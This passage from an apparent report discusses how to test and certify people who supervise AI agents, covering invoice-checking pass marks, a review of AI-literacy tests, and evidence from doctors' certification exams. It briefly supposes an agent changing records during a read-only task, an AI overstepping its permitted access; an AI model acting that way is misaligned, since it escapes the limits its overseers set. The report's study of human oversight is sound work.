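The averages add up to 3.5, so a candidate needs four out of five. The judges should set a separate pass mark for correct drafts by estimating how often the borderline clerk would leave each one alone. With a single total, a clerk could make up for missed errors by approving plenty of correct invoices. Some errors may also warrant a separate rule, as changed bank accounts did in the programme for ten clerks.

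The method depends on the judges knowing what a borderline clerk can do. Participants in the experiments described earlier often missed half of the errors and still felt confident, so the judges may well expect too much. Trying the test on real clerks and showing the judges the results should help. Even a realistic pass mark is based on what competent clerks achieve, which may not be enough to protect the company. If competent clerks miss a fifth of the fraudulent invoices, raising the pass mark will leave the company with fewer supervisors, and holding risky payments automatically would probably protect it better.

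### Whether a validated test already exists

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviewed 24 publications on measuring how well people use AI. None contained a validated test of an individual's full set of skills for controlling agents, a result that Peh and colleagues cite. These skills include granting only the permissions a task needs, noticing when new evidence makes a plan wrong, returning to a safe earlier state, arranging independent review, and checking an agent's claim that it has finished.

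Such a test may still exist, because Verí worked alone, searched selectively and limits the finding to the publications reviewed. Some tests cover parts of the set. In training for US Navy robotics work, for example, researchers learned more about applied skill from a scenario resembling the job than from general AI tests. That assessment suits one setting, and nobody has established standard scores for other jobs.

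Verí also combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on objective tests. The correlation was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.16. All three studies came from one research programme, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. Questionnaires about specific habits can predict performance better. In research on a 13-question scale of critical thinking about AI, people who reported more checking and reflection also judged the truth of an AI system's claims more accurately. An employer might use such a scale to plan training.

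Verí proposes testing knowledge, checking, reliance and control of agents separately, so that a good score in one cannot hide a failure in another. Someone who explains language models perfectly would still fail if they let an agent change records during a read-only task. Nobody has yet tested whether this combination of tests predicts performance at work.

### What doctors' examinations predict

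Medicine has been checking whether certification predicts good work for much longer. In 1990 the American Board of Internal Medicine began issuing certificates that expired after ten years, while doctors certified earlier kept theirs for life. In 2014, Hayes and colleagues compared 105 doctors from the two groups at four hospitals for US veterans and found no significant difference on ten measures of patient care. In the same year, Gray and colleagues found that the renewal requirement made no detectable difference to hospital admissions that good outpatient care can prevent, although the cost of care grew slightly less under the requirement.

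Doctors' exam scores have predicted more about patient outcomes than the renewal requirement has. In a 2021 study, Gray and colleagues compared doctors' scores on the diagnostic questions in their recertification exam with the outcomes of patients who came to them with new problems that are easy to misdiagnose. Patients of doctors in the top third had about three fewer deaths per 1,000 visits over the next 90 days than patients of doctors in the bottom third. In a 2024 study of nearly 7,000 hospital doctors, patients of those who scored in the top quarter on their first certification exam were about 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the doctors during training did not predict these deaths.

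The researchers did not assign patients to doctors at random, and several of the researchers worked for the board that runs the exam. Even so, the results are evidence that a written exam can measure something that matters at work. They also suggest that a manager's good opinion of a clerk is no substitute for a test. But the doctors' exam covered diagnosis, which is their daily work. An AI governance exam is much less closely related to checking invoices, and nobody has shown that its scores predict how many errors people catch.

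The two sets of findings are compatible, because weak doctors may pass a renewal exam along with strong ones, and doctors with lifetime certificates may keep learning without being required to. An employer that records only "certified" does not keep the scores, which may be the most informative part of the result.

### Whether to certify people now

Interface advises waiting for validated tests before issuing certificates of AI literacy. That advice applies at least as strongly to certificates for supervising agents, a skill for which Verí found no complete test. If a certificate is introduced too early, training companies may teach whatever its exam happens to contain. The certificate could also harm its holder. If a certified clerk approves a bad payment, the employer can point to the certificate and blame the clerk, even if the clerk had ten seconds to read the invoice.

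There is a reasonable case for adopting an imperfect common standard now. Companies are already appointing supervisors, and without a standard they have to compare courses by their advertising. Maundrill reports that in a 2025 ISACA poll of more than 3,000 specialists, 32% said their organisation gave no employees any AI training. A small firm cannot write its own exam, and a clerk who changes jobs has no good way to prove a skill learned at the previous one. Examiners also need people to take a test before they can improve it, which is why ISC2 wanted thousands of volunteers for its pilot.

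According to Interface, the British government set a benchmark for basic AI skills, assesses short courses against it, and gives people who complete them a digital badge. The benchmark sets a minimum for what the courses contain, but employers could mistake the badge for proof that its holder can supervise an AI agent.

Interface has the better argument on any certificate that declares someone a competent supervisor of AI agents, because no examiner can yet support that claim. A common standard could start with how employers and examiners report results. A record might state that in March 2027 a clerk caught 27 of 30 planted errors and wrongly stopped 2 of 60 correct drafts, and name the agent, its version and the kinds of error in the test. A new employer could see that the test had not included a false supplier, and test the clerk on that before handing over the payment run. If many companies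 kept records in the same form, researchers could compare them with the errors clerks later missed at work, and find out which tests predict those errors well enough to justify a certificate.
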